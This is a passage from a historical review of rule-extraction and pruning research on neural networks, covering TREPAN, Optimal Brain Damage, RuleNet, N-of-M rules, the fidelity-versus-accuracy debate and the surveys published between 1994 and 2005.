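A leaf is finished when it almost certainly contains only one class. With Craven's formula and the settings used in 1995, 52 cases are enough if they all have the same answer. The user can also limit the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 tests.

### How the trees compared

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in 468 DNA sequences, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples), and guessing the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes. They compared its trees with those that two programs learned directly from the data. C4.5 uses one condition per test, and ID2-of-3 uses N-of-M tests. All the figures are for cases outside the training set:

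| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the other trees on every problem, and only the differences for promoters could easily have been due to chance. They were always less accurate than the networks. For promoters, they agreed with the correct answer more often than with the network they were meant to describe.

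| Average size of tree | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Tests, ID2-of-3 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| Tests, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditions, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Conditions, ID2-of-3 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |
| Conditions, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

Craven and Shavlik concluded that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as ordinary decision trees, but they did not ask any readers to use them. They limited TREPAN's trees, but not C4.5's, to 15 tests, and TREPAN's still contained more conditions on every problem except the protein one. When Craven later raised the limit to 31 tests, TREPAN's trees for the promoter problem averaged 105.5 conditions, compared with 7.0 for C4.5's.

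Craven also applied TREPAN to networks that other people had built without extraction in mind. One, by Robert Crites and Andrew Barto, controlled the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether each should stop at the next floor. A tree with only four tests made the same decision as the network about 90% of the time, even with traffic patterns missing from its training data. Most of the disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. The fidelity measure gives these the same weight as serious disagreements, so it made the tree look worse than it was.

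### Which questions to ask

Craven tested TREPAN's parts by removing them one at a time, on six problems. Growing the tree one level at a time instead of leaf by leaf made almost no difference to fidelity. Changing the queries mattered more. Fidelity fell on three of the six problems when TREPAN drew the invented cases evenly from all possible values instead of following the training data, and also on three when it made no extra queries.

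On one problem, telephone-line fault diagnosis, fidelity was higher without the extra queries. The measurements in those data depend on one another, but TREPAN samples each one independently, so many of the cases it generated could never have occurred. Fitting them took up part of the tree's limited size.

Yet impossible cases can be informative. The network that went by spots did so because every spotted mushroom in its training set also smelled foul. A tree built from those mushrooms alone could test for smell and still match the network every time. Finding the difference requires a query about a spotted mushroom with no smell, which TREPAN makes because it draws the features separately. Unrealistic queries can thus show which features the network relies on, although realistic ones give a better score on ordinary test cases. A safety inspector may care more about which features the network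 uses than about that score, and may also care about rare cases, which hardly affect a fidelity score.

### The difficulty of finding the shortest rules

In 1996 Mostefa Golea gave a theoretical reason for settling for an approximation. According to Zhou's summary in *Rule Extraction* (2004), extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is extracting them directly from the data. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

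A simple construction shows why finding the shortest description of a network is hard. A logical formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)" can be turned into a network with one hidden unit for each bracket, which comes on if any of the bracket's conditions is true, and an output unit that comes on only if all the hidden units are on. If no combination of inputs satisfies the formula, the shortest correct description of the network is "always off". A program that always found the shortest description would therefore determine whether any given formula of this kind can be satisfied, which is the best-known NP-hard problem.

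This concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier. TREPAN is fast because its tree need not match the network exactly, but Craven could not guarantee how much computation a given level of fidelity would take.

The shortest rules may not even be unique. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, proved that a network has only one set of rules without redundancy if the rules never use "not", but that this can fail if they do. Suppose that a network comes on unless its three inputs are all the same. Two sets of rules describe it perfectly:

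- A and not B; B and not C; C and not A
- B and not A; C and not B; A and not C

The sets are equally short, and the network's answers give no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Imitation and explanation

The most basic objection to this approach is that imitating a network's answers does not reveal how it computes them. The trained and hand-designed XOR networks use their hidden units in opposite ways, one to detect that neither input is on and the other to detect that both are. The rule "exactly one input is on" describes the output of both networks with perfect fidelity but leaves out this difference.

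TREPAN would work just as well on a program with no hidden units, such as one that gives each case the label of the most similar known case. Craven and Shavlik counted this generality as an advantage, and it is one for an engineer who wants to predict a system's answers or find the conditions under which it fails. It does not help a psychologist who wants to know whether a model of reading handles "pint" by the same process as "tint", because two models could pronounce every word identically even if only one of them used the same process for both words.

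Zhou argues that people who want to understand a network should judge rules by fidelity and ignore accuracy, since rules that correct the network's mistakes cannot show how it works. Zhou is right to set accuracy aside, but the XOR networks show that even perfect fidelity is not enough to understand a network. For networks built from existing rules, Craven suggested combining the two approaches by reading the units that still had a clear meaning after training and using queries for the rest.

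## Did understanding a network make it work better?

Many researchers hoped that looking inside networks would help improve their performance as well as explain it. Wermter thought that understanding networks better was important for "improving the network performance". *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1989) proposed using the knowledge in a network for "understanding the network's behavior and improving its performance". Two years later, *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky) argued that networks would perform higher cognitive tasks better "if they incorporate rules rather than eliminate them".

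"Better performance" can mean two things. The network itself may improve, for example when researchers remove a useless part and retrain the rest. Or the network may stay the same while a system built from it, such as a set of rules, makes fewer mistakes. An engineer might be content with either result, but showing one doesn't establish the other.

Wermter's article does not test his claim about the network. The network that labelled phrases in his speech system was right on 84% of new data, which left plenty of room for improvement. He examined a small version of it with five techniques, but did not use what he found to change either network.

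### Trimming units

Mozer and Smolensky wrote that a network, like a brain, looks from the inside like "a big pile of goo". They wanted to know which units mattered, and defined the relevance of a unit as the amount by which the network's error rises without it:

ρ = E(without the unit) − E(with the unit)

Measuring directly how much the error changes when a unit is removed takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit. A faster method multiplies each unit's output by a factor α, where 1 leaves the unit alone and 0 silences it. Backpropagation can calculate how fast the error changes as α starts to fall from 1. The method uses this rate, −∂E/∂α, to estimate how much the error would change if α fell all the way to 0.

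The estimate can go wrong, as the five-word network with the long and short "i" shows. With the error measured as the plain difference between output and target, added up over the five words, the figures are:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 1.71 | 0.95 |
| Estimate from the derivative | 0.22 | 0.35 |

According to the estimate, unit 1 is the one to remove, but removing it does more damage. The word "hive" has little effect on the estimate because the sigmoid is almost flat there, yet removing unit 1 would reverse the network's answer for it. For "give", the estimate predicts that removing unit 1 would reduce the error by 0.73, but the total error is only 0.12.

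In Mozer and Smolensky's tests, the estimates ranked units sensibly. One network had four inputs, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so it needed only the first. Its weights roughly followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for the first input and within 0.03 of zero for the others. A Hinton diagram of this network would have made the second input look important too.

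Another network's output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, which is enough for 15 of the 16 patterns, and another learned the exception. The estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the usual squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. This happened because the derivative of squared error shrinks as an output nears its target, and the network always learned the exception last.

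Removing the exception unit leaves a network that follows one simple rule and gets one pattern wrong. Mozer and Smolensky thought this loss of accuracy could be worthwhile, since someone who wants to understand a network may prefer a simple one that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right.

To get better performance, they trained a network with more hidden units than it needed, removed the least relevant one, retrained the rest, and repeated this a fixed number of times. They compared the result with networks that had the smaller number of hidden units from the start. In the multiplexer problem, two inputs select which of four others the output should copy. The other problem pairs random inputs with random outputs. A run failed if the network had not learned its training patterns after 1,000 sweeps:

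| Problem | Hidden units | Failures, small from the start | Failures, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | 4 | 17% | 0% |
| Random pairs | 2 | 17% | 8.3% |

The trimmed multiplexer networks also needed slightly less training in total, with a median of 45 sweeps compared with 52. But on one of the ten sets of random pairs, trimming raised the failure rate from 38% to 55%.

These results are only about learning the training patterns. Mozer and Smolensky wrote that generalisation would "hopefully" improve, but they did not test it on new cases, and random pairs contain nothing to generalise. Much of the success also came from starting with a larger network, which found a solution more easily. Removing a hidden unit often did no harm even before retraining, so the choice of unit may not have mattered much.

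The choice of which inputs to remove mattered in a test with toy trains. Seven features described the trains, and either of two pairs of features was enough to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones. Skeletonization found one of these pairs in all 100 runs. Removing features at random would succeed 9.5% of the time, and other procedures tested succeeded 50% to 90% of the time.

### Deleting weights

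In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla of AT&T Bell Laboratories pruned a network that read handwritten postal codes and tested it on data not used in training. They reasoned that, with a fixed amount of training data, a network with too many weights generalises badly and one with too few cannot represent the data.

They looked for weights whose deletion would raise the training error least. If every weight u changes by a small amount δu, the error changes by approximately

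δE = Σ g·δu + ½ Σ h·(δu)² + cross terms

where g is the slope of the error for that weight and h is its curvature, or how sharply the error bends around the weight's present value. The cross terms describe the effects of changing two weights together. At the end of training the error is at a minimum, so the slopes are zero. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the cross terms. Deleting a weight changes it by −u, so the expected rise in error, which they called the weight's saliency, is

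s = h·u² / 2

A weight of 2.0 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 8 has a saliency of 1.0, so removing the smaller weight should increase the network's error more. A procedure much like backpropagation calculates the curvatures with a similar amount of computation.

The digit network had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 adjustable weights, because many connections shared a weight. Le Cun and colleagues trained it on about 9,300 digits and tested it on 3,350. After they deleted up to 1,500 of the weights and retrained the rest, the error on both sets was almost the same as before. Deleting the smallest weights first did more harm, and deleting weights at random did too much harm to show on the same graph. The formula predicted the error well for the first 800 or so deletions, after which the terms it neglected became important.

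In this experiment, the pruned network performed about as well as the original. Performance improved when the researchers used the saliencies to redesign a network by hand. They charted them for an earlier digit network with 10,000 adjustable numbers and were surprised to find that several large groups of these numbers were unnecessary. They removed the whole second-to-last layer, which halved the total. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

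Working from the charts cut the number of parameters by a factor of four, and automatic deletion cut it by a further factor of more than two. The network became much faster and slightly more accurate. Le Cun and colleagues stressed that they had started with a state-of-the-art network, since a badly designed one would have been easy to improve.

This is close to what Wermter had in mind. People measured what happened inside a trained network and used the measurements to improve its design. But they learned only which parts could be removed, not what any part represented, and most of the improvement was in size and speed.

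Hassibi and Stork argued in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. Their method uses all the second derivatives, including those behind the cross terms. The difference matters when a function is split between two weights, as weight decay had sometimes caused in the family-tree network. If two weights of 1 always receive the same input, deleting either one raises the error, so each has a high saliency. But the other could grow to 2 and make up for the loss, which can be detected only from the cross terms.

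Hassibi and Stork listed better generalisation among the benefits of pruning, and mentioned that pruning sometimes makes rule extraction possible. A smaller network has less room for accidental patterns and is also easier to read, so when pruning improves both accuracy and readability, this is not evidence that the readability caused the accuracy. A computer can do all of the pruning without anyone understanding the resulting network.

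### Training under the constraint of readability

A pruned network can still be unreadable. McMillan and colleagues went further with RuleNet, which they kept close to a set of readable rules throughout training. Its task was to turn one string of four letters into another. In one set of examples, "hedk" became "kheh" and "cldk" became "khlc". Both followed the rule that if the first letter is f, g or h, or the third is a, b, c, d or i, the output is the fourth letter, then an h, then the second letter and the first. RuleNet had to learn both the groups of letters and the rules.

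Category units sort the letter in each position into groups. Condition units, one for each rule, respond to these categories and compete, so that ideally only one is on. Each condition unit controls its own table of weights, which carries letters from input to output. With x for the input, p for the activation of a condition unit and A for its table, the output is

y = Σ p·A·x

where the sum covers all the rules.

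Each rule corresponds to a template, an ideal set of weights like those Alexander and Mozer later used for N-of-M rules. For example, a condition unit that requires two categories at once has two equal weights and a bias that they can overcome only together. In the output tables, each block of weights between an input position and an output position must either copy the letter or do nothing.

RuleNet starts training with a single rule. It trains for 500 to 5,000 sweeps under constraints that keep the weights near the templates, and then a step called projection replaces the learned weights with the closest template. RuleNet then gets another rule and trains again, until its rules cover all the training examples. In one run with 200 examples, two rules covered 24.5% of them after 8,000 sweeps, three covered 52% after 12,000, and five covered all of them after 20,000. These five were the rules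 that had generated the data, with different names for the groups.

McMillan and colleagues compared RuleNet with an ordinary network, and with a design by Robert Jacobs and others that has nearly the same structure as RuleNet but no templates. All three learned the training examples perfectly. These are their scores on new strings:

| Rules behind the data | Training strings | Test strings | RuleNet | Jacobs design | Ordinary network |
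|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 1,635 | 100% | 22% | 27% |
| 3 | 45 | 1,380 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 45 | 1,380 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 75 | 1,995 | 100% | 27% | 35% |

This is the largest improvement to a network itself in any of these studies. The comparison with the Jacobs design suggests that the templates and projection produced it, rather than the arrangement of units. But the strings came from the kind of rule that RuleNet can express. The templates gave the network the form of the answer in advance, which helps a great deal when it has only 45 examples, and the score did not depend on whether anyone could read the rules.

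McMillan and colleagues also tried RuleNet on English sentences, where it had to work out the role of each noun. In "The boy ate the pasta with the fork", for example, the fork is an instrument, but in "The boy ate the pasta with cheese" the cheese describes the pasta. RuleNet formed six rules from 152 sentences, and the rules handled 97% of those sentences and 84% of 1,307 new ones. The researchers give no score for an ordinary network on the same sentences, so the experiment does not show whether the rules helped with language.

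### Rules that beat their network

Towell and Shavlik left the trained network unchanged and compared it with the N-of-M rules they extracted from it. They used two DNA problems: recognizing promoters and recognizing splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a sequence. In their early tests on both problems, the rules made fewer errors on new sequences than the networks did, and the difference was statistically significant.

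Towell and Shavlik suspected that the networks had overfitted and that extracting rules had undone some of the damage, so they changed the training to reduce overfitting. In the experiments they reported at the 1991 NIPS conference, for instance, they held back a tenth of the examples to decide when to stop training. The networks then performed better, the rules performed about as well as before, and the difference between them was no longer significant on either problem.

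This supports their explanation and also shows that better training could give the network the same gain without extraction. Two other observations point to overfitting. The rules did almost as well on new sequences as on the training set, while the networks' performance dropped more. Extraction also deletes links, much as skeletonization deletes units and Optimal Brain Damage deletes weights.

The unit Z, with its three heavy links of 6.1 and four light ones of 1.1, shows how deleting links can correct an error. If its threshold is 10.4, one heavy input and all four light ones reach 10.5 and turn it on. Suppose the correct rule is "2 of A, C, F" and no training example has that combination of inputs. Training then doesn't correct the unit, but the extraction program deletes the light links because the training examples can be classified correctly without them, so the extracted rule avoids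 the network's error. If the light inputs did matter in that rare case, the same deletion would introduce an error.

The MONK's problems allowed a cleaner test because the correct rules were known. Towell and Shavlik built networks from faulty versions of the rules and increased the number of training examples until the network, or the rules extracted from it, classified all 432 figures correctly. For 12 of the 13 kinds of fault they compared, the N-of-M rules needed fewer examples than the network. Whenever the rules succeeded and the network did not, the network had classified all its training examples correctly. Its errors on the other figures came from links with small weights that had picked up accidental correlations.

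Extracting rules from a network does not always improve accuracy. On both DNA problems, the rules from Towell and Shavlik's subset search were significantly worse than the networks. TREPAN's trees were always less accurate than the networks they described, and Alexander and Mozer's promoter rule was less accurate by almost seven percentage points. But Zhou cites six publications in which extracted rules generalised better than their network, including work by Fu, by Craven and Shavlik, and by Setiono.

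Rules extracted from a network also have to compete with rules produced without one. Towell and Shavlik accepted that extraction would have "little value" if it lost the network's advantage over such methods. For promoters, their rules were significantly more accurate than those of C4.5 and of two programs that used the biologists' starting rules without a network. For splice junctions, C4.5 did about as well as the network and its N-of-M rules. The advantage on promoters may be partly due to how well the N-of-M form suits DNA.

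### Why an automaton can outlast its network

The case that a system extracted from a network can outperform it is clearest for recurrent networks. Giles and colleagues reported in 1992 that some of their extracted automata classified unseen strings better than the original networks did. Ororbia, Xing and colleagues, a group that included Giles, later found the same in some cases for networks trained on Tomita's languages.

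The likely reason is the instability that Omlin and Giles blamed for errors on long strings, since a small error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a unit should stay on while the network reads a long string. It has a weight of 3 from itself and a bias of −1.5, and the other units pull its activation down by 0.02 at every step. Starting from 0.90, its activation goes

0.75, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.49

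After six symbols it is below 0.5, and the network has in effect forgotten.

An automaton extracted with two intervals per unit does not lose the stored value. The first symbol takes the unit from 0.90 to 0.75. Both values count as high, so the search records a state that leads back to itself. This is like resetting the unit to 1 after every symbol. Each symbol then lowers the activation from 1 to 0.80, which is still high, and the reset removes the loss before the next symbol arrives, so errors cannot build up.

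The benefit depends on the task having discrete states and on each activation being rounded to the right one. An activation rounded to the wrong state gives the automaton a wrong transition, which it repeats every time. Rounding also discards any information carried by the values in between, and the automaton from the school reader predicted the categories of fewer words correctly than its network did. Das and Mozer's DOLCE, by contrast, used gradual rounding during training to improve the network itself.

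### Reinsertion, transfer and debugging

Researchers could also put extracted rules back into a network and continue training. RuleNet does this at every projection, but McMillan and colleagues did not report results for a version with the constraints but without projection, so it is unclear how much the reinsertion contributed. Towell and Shavlik planned a similar method that would alternate between ordinary training and rounding the weights into groups. They mentioned it as current work in their 1993 article but gave no results.

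They also expected rules to carry knowledge from one task to another. They compared a trained network to Fermat, who announced a wonderful proof but left no record of it. Their conference paper ends by stating that extracted rules allow learning to be transferred to related problems, but neither article tests this. A fair test would start one network from the extracted rules, another from the old network's weights and a third from random weights. Including the old weights matters because Lorien Pratt and colleagues had already transferred learning between networks in 1991 without extracting rules.

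Debugging is the most plausible of these uses, but there is little evidence for it. Gallant's mistaken hydrogen diagnosis is an error that a rule can expose. Towell and Shavlik wanted their system to flag rules for review when a unit's meaning had shifted. Wermter's record of the training errors showed that his network learned prepositional groups last, which suggests giving it more examples of them. To show that any of this helps, a researcher would have to correct the fault and measure performance on new cases before and after. Le Cun and colleagues came closest to such a repair when they removed a whole layer.

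### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou argued in 2004 that researchers had been pursuing both fidelity and accuracy without noticing that the two goals conflict. When a network gets a case wrong, the extracted rules cannot both match its answer (fidelity) and give the correct one (accuracy). With Jiang and Chen, Zhou had developed an extraction method that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one setting, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another.

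The definitions of fidelity and accuracy also limit how large the conflict can be. The rules and the network can differ in accuracy only because of cases on which they disagree, so

| accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network | ≤ 1 − fidelity

If a network is right 90% of the time and its rules 93% of the time, their fidelity is at most 97%. Someone who looks only at the overall scores may therefore consider the conflict trivial. It looks more serious in Towell and Shavlik's figures for how often their N-of-M rules agreed with the network on the training examples:

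| Problem | Agreement when the network was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | 98% | 10% |

The rules extracted from the promoter network corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes on the training set. A sequence either is or isn't a promoter, so the rules were right whenever they disagreed with a wrong answer from the network. That is excellent for a biologist who wants to find promoters, but the rules can't explain why the network made those mistakes, because they don't reproduce them.

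Zhou therefore distinguished rule extraction "using" neural networks from rule extraction "for" them. Extraction "using" networks treats the network as a tool for producing accurate, readable rules, and he recommended leaving fidelity out of the evaluation. Extraction "for" networks aims to understand the network, and there he recommended leaving out accuracy instead. He added that people who want accurate rules should use another learning method if it is more accurate than a network on their problem.

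He went too far in writing that fidelity has nothing to do with producing accurate rules. Cases with known correct answers are often scarce, but a network can label any number of invented cases, which is how TREPAN avoided running out of data. Agreement with a good network is therefore a useful guide while the rules are being built, although only the correct answers can show how accurate the finished rules are.

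The distinction still affects how to read the performance claim. Where extracted rules are right and the network is wrong, the rules no longer describe the network, so that part of their advantage cannot come from describing it more faithfully. Bullinaria's bank can truthfully give a rejected borrower a rule as the reason if it has replaced its network with the more accurate rules. But if it keeps the network and only quotes the rules, they may not explain the decision to applicants whom the network wrongly refused.

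## What the surveys concluded, 1994 to 2005

Surveys of knowledge extraction became less hopeful between 1994 and 2005. In March 1994 Baron divided the work into four areas: the interpretation of hidden units, rules, automata and sensitivity analysis. Baron found all four promising and concluded that networks might no longer be black boxes.

The evidence for this was thin. Baron's reference list has 13 entries and omits the work on rules by Fu and by Towell and Shavlik, the cluster analysis of NETtalk, and everything by Elman. Baron's only evidence from rules about real subjects was the doctors' opinion of Gallant's rules. Baron added that measuring the quality of a set of rules remained difficult.

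### The 1995 classification

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed comparing extraction methods on five dimensions. Their scheme became the standard, and they explained it again for medical readers in *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (2001).

*Expressive power* is the form of the output. Most methods produced ordinary if-then rules, and others produced fuzzy rules, N-of-M rules or decision trees. A 1996 method by Saito and Nakano was designed to find scientific laws. Each hidden unit in its network raises its inputs to powers and multiplies the results. The powers are the unit's weights, so anyone can read them from the trained network. Under Kepler's third law, for example, a planet's year is proportional to its distance from the Sun to the power of 1.5, so a network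 that has learned this law has a weight of 1.5. The method found both Kepler's third law and Boyle's law for gases in real data.

*Translucency* is how far a method looks inside the network. A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them, so it must treat every unit's output as yes or no. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. The network labels a set of cases, and a program that learns from examples turns these cases into rules. The network's labels never contradict one another, although labels in real data often do. An eclectic method also uses a learning program but gives it information from the network's weights.

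*Portability* is the range of networks a method can handle. A method that needs specially trained networks has low portability, and retraining an existing network to suit the method may produce a worse network.

*Quality* covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency.

*Algorithmic complexity* is how fast the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem. Shortcuts that speed up an exhaustive search may miss an important rule that applies to only a few cases.

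Consistency has had two meanings. In the 2001 chapter, an extraction program is consistent if it produces the same rules every time it runs on the same network. A program with no random steps always meets this definition, even if retraining the network would change every rule. Jacobsson's 2006 thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, which includes a review published in 2005, defines consistency as the extent to which different networks trained on the same task yield equivalent rules. This definition is more useful to a scientist, who wants to know whether the rules reflect the subject or chance effects of one training run.

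Andrews and colleagues doubted that a method could do well on every criterion at once. They put accuracy and fidelity ahead of comprehensibility for patient monitoring and other safety-critical uses, although a safety inspector still has to understand the rules. They also wrote that extraction could not yet prove that a network met a specification, but Thrun's method does prove individual rules.

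### Classifying three methods

Fu's KT algorithm and TREPAN are easy to classify. DEDEC, a method that Tickle and others developed in Brisbane from 1994, is an example of the eclectic kind. It uses a trained network's weights to identify the most important inputs. It then uses the network to label selected cases and learns rules from them, guided by this information about the inputs.

Garson's method ranks inputs by their share of the weights. For each hidden unit, it calculates what fraction of the incoming weight belongs to each input, ignoring signs. It then averages these fractions, counting each hidden unit in proportion to its outgoing weight. Suppose inputs A and B have weights of 3 and 1 to the first hidden unit and 1 and 1 to the second, and the hidden units have outgoing weights of 4 and 2. A's share is (0.75 × 4 + 0.5 × 2) / 6 = 67%, and B's is 33%. Because the calculation ignores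 signs, an input that affects the output by two routes that cancel out can still get a large share.

| | KT | TREPAN | DEDEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive power | if-then rules | decision tree with N-of-M tests | symbolic rules |
| Translucency | decompositional | pedagogical | eclectic |
| Portability | layered networks whose units are nearly off or nearly on | any program that classifies cases | several kinds of layered network |
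| Complexity | exponential, unless the user limits the conditions per rule | the user limits the size of the tree | ranking the inputs narrows the search |

The table omits quality because, as Jacobsson points out, the quality of a set of rules depends on the network and the task as well as the method.

Thrun's validity interval analysis is harder to classify. Andrews and colleagues call it the "epitome" of a pedagogical approach because its rules connect inputs directly to outputs. But the analysis uses every weight in the network to prove those rules, so it does not treat the network as a black box. Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method can use Fu's search to check its rules. Andrews and colleagues classify this version as decompositional in one passage and eclectic in another.

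These difficulties arise because translucency combines what the rules describe (single units or the whole network) with what the method uses (the weights or only the network's answers). In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, Craven and Shavlik (1997) considered only what the rules describe. They called a method local if its rules describe units and global if its rules describe the network. By this definition, Thrun's method is global without contradiction.

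### Recurrent networks and the missing theory

The 1995 scheme dealt mainly with rules extracted from networks without memory. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *The truth will come to light*, extended it to recurrent networks and to other forms of output, such as finite automata. According to Jacobsson, they also added a fourth kind of translucency, "compositional", for methods that analyse groups of units. Such a term was needed for Giles's method, which reads all the hidden units together as one state.

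Tickle and colleagues also called for a consistent theory to replace what had been "a disparate collection of empirical results". Golea, one of those colleagues, had made a start by proving that extraction can be NP-hard, but a user still could not predict how large or how faithful the rules from a particular network would be.

### The case for networks in data mining

Craven and Shavlik argued that it makes sense to train a network and extract a description from it where networks have a more suitable inductive bias than decision trees. Infinitely many models fit any finite set of examples, so every learning program must favour some of them. This tendency is its inductive bias, and it depends on which models the program can express and which of those it prefers.

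They also answered the complaint that networks take too long to train. Backpropagation can update the weights after every example, so one pass through a very large data set is often enough for a reasonably good solution.

Their main evidence came from five problems. Accuracy is for cases outside the training set:

| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Conditions in TREPAN's tree | Conditions in C4.5's tree |
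|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 105.5 | 7.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Exchange rates | 61.6% | 60.6% | 54.6% | 14.0 | 53.0 |

Craven and Shavlik chose these problems because networks did better on them than C4.5, so the table does not show how often networks do better. They judged the trees to be roughly comparable in size, which is true on average (48 conditions for TREPAN and 53 for C4.5), but TREPAN's tree was 15 times as large as C4.5's for promoters and about a quarter of the size for exchange rates.

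They also described a study in which Lawrence and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks that predicted five exchange rates. The researchers reduced the recent changes in each rate to one of three symbols. A network then used the last three symbols to predict whether the rate would rise or fall the next day. The networks were right 53.4% of the time and the automata 53.1%, both better than guessing.

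Another result in the article weakens the case for extraction. Jeffrey Jackson and Craven had developed a program called BBP, which builds a network with no hidden units by adding one yes-or-no input at a time. Each input votes for or against the class with a weight of ln((1 − e)/e), where e is its error rate. Gallant's formula for the best weights in the lemonade factory is the same. An input that is wrong on 20% of the examples gets a weight of 1.39. The program then reduces the importance of the examples this input got right to a quarter, so that they count as much in total as the ones it got wrong. This favours choosing a next input that corrects those mistakes.

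| Problem | Network accuracy | BBP accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Features used by network | Features used by BBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 93.6% | 93.6% | 84.9% | 464 | 171 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 57 | 30 |
| Splice junctions | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 60 | 56 |

Promoters had been a favourite test for extraction since Towell and Shavlik. On this test, a network without hidden units was more accurate than both the ordinary network and TREPAN's tree, which had more than 100 conditions. The network without hidden units was also easier to read than the ordinary network, because each weight had a simple meaning. A biologist who wanted an accurate and readable model could have used it without needing extraction.

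### Less impact than expected

In 1997 Craven and Shavlik concluded that neural networks belonged among the tools of data mining. In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), they wrote that nearly a decade of active research on rule extraction had had less impact than it should have. They believed that describing complex models comprehensibly was more important than ever, and that extraction could still succeed if researchers addressed several commonly overlooked issues.

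Jacobsson's review repeats some of their advice. They wanted users to be able to trade fidelity against comprehensibility, and methods that quickly give a rough description and refine it for as long as the user is willing to wait. They also wanted methods that work on any model, not only neural networks. TREPAN already partly met all these goals, since it grows its tree one test at a time and needs only a model's outputs.

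They also urged researchers to publish their software and to work with people who already had networks they wanted to understand. Jacobsson added that nobody has time to develop both an advanced network and an advanced extraction method. This advice suggests that the field had little impact partly because researchers tested methods mostly on their own networks and outsiders could not easily try them.

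### Jacobsson's review of recurrent networks

Jacobsson found the 1995 scheme less useful for recurrent networks, because nearly all methods for these networks have the same translucency and portability. Jacobsson instead compared how the methods divide the activations into states, how they find the transitions between states, and what kind of machine they produce.

Researchers had used eight techniques to divide the activations, from equal intervals to several kinds of clustering, but no study had compared them for extraction. Researchers found transitions in two ways. Giles's search tries every symbol in every state, so the automaton has no gaps or contradictions, but it may include many situations that never occur in practice. Other researchers recorded only what the network did with real sequences. The automaton from the school reader, for example, had only 62 of the 180 transitions that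 18 states and ten word categories require, and relied on its "rescue" state for the rest.

In 1999 Vahed and Omlin extracted automata without using the hidden units. They recorded the network's output for every string up to a certain length and gave the results to a standard program for learning automata. They reported that this recovered the correct automaton more often than methods based on clustering. Jacobsson found almost no other experiments that compared extraction methods. The number of strings to test grows quickly with the size of the alphabet, from 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols with a two-symbol alphabet, counting the empty string, to more than 11 billion with a ten-symbol alphabet.

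Several studies had found that automata generalised better than their networks, but none had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Most of the networks had learned their tasks well, which makes the two scores nearly equal. The networks were also small, and Jacobsson wondered how many researchers had used two or three hidden units just so they could plot the activations. Jacobsson accepted Kolen's objection, but thought researchers should respond by measuring how well a finite automaton approximates a network.

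The most widely used method in 2005 was still the oldest, by Giles and colleagues. Later papers cited it but often did not cite one another. Jacobsson argued that if extraction had really succeeded, it would have been among the first tools researchers used on a new kind of recurrent network, and concluded, "But we are not there yet."

The surveys also gave little evidence that extraction could improve a network. Jacobsson proposed, as a challenge for the future, marking the automaton states in which the network makes errors, tracing the errors to their source, and retraining the network only in those situations. Andrews and colleagues listed better generalisation among the benefits of extraction, arguing that rules can reveal gaps in the training set for the user to fill, but they gave no example of anyone doing this.

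### Cluster trees and human readers

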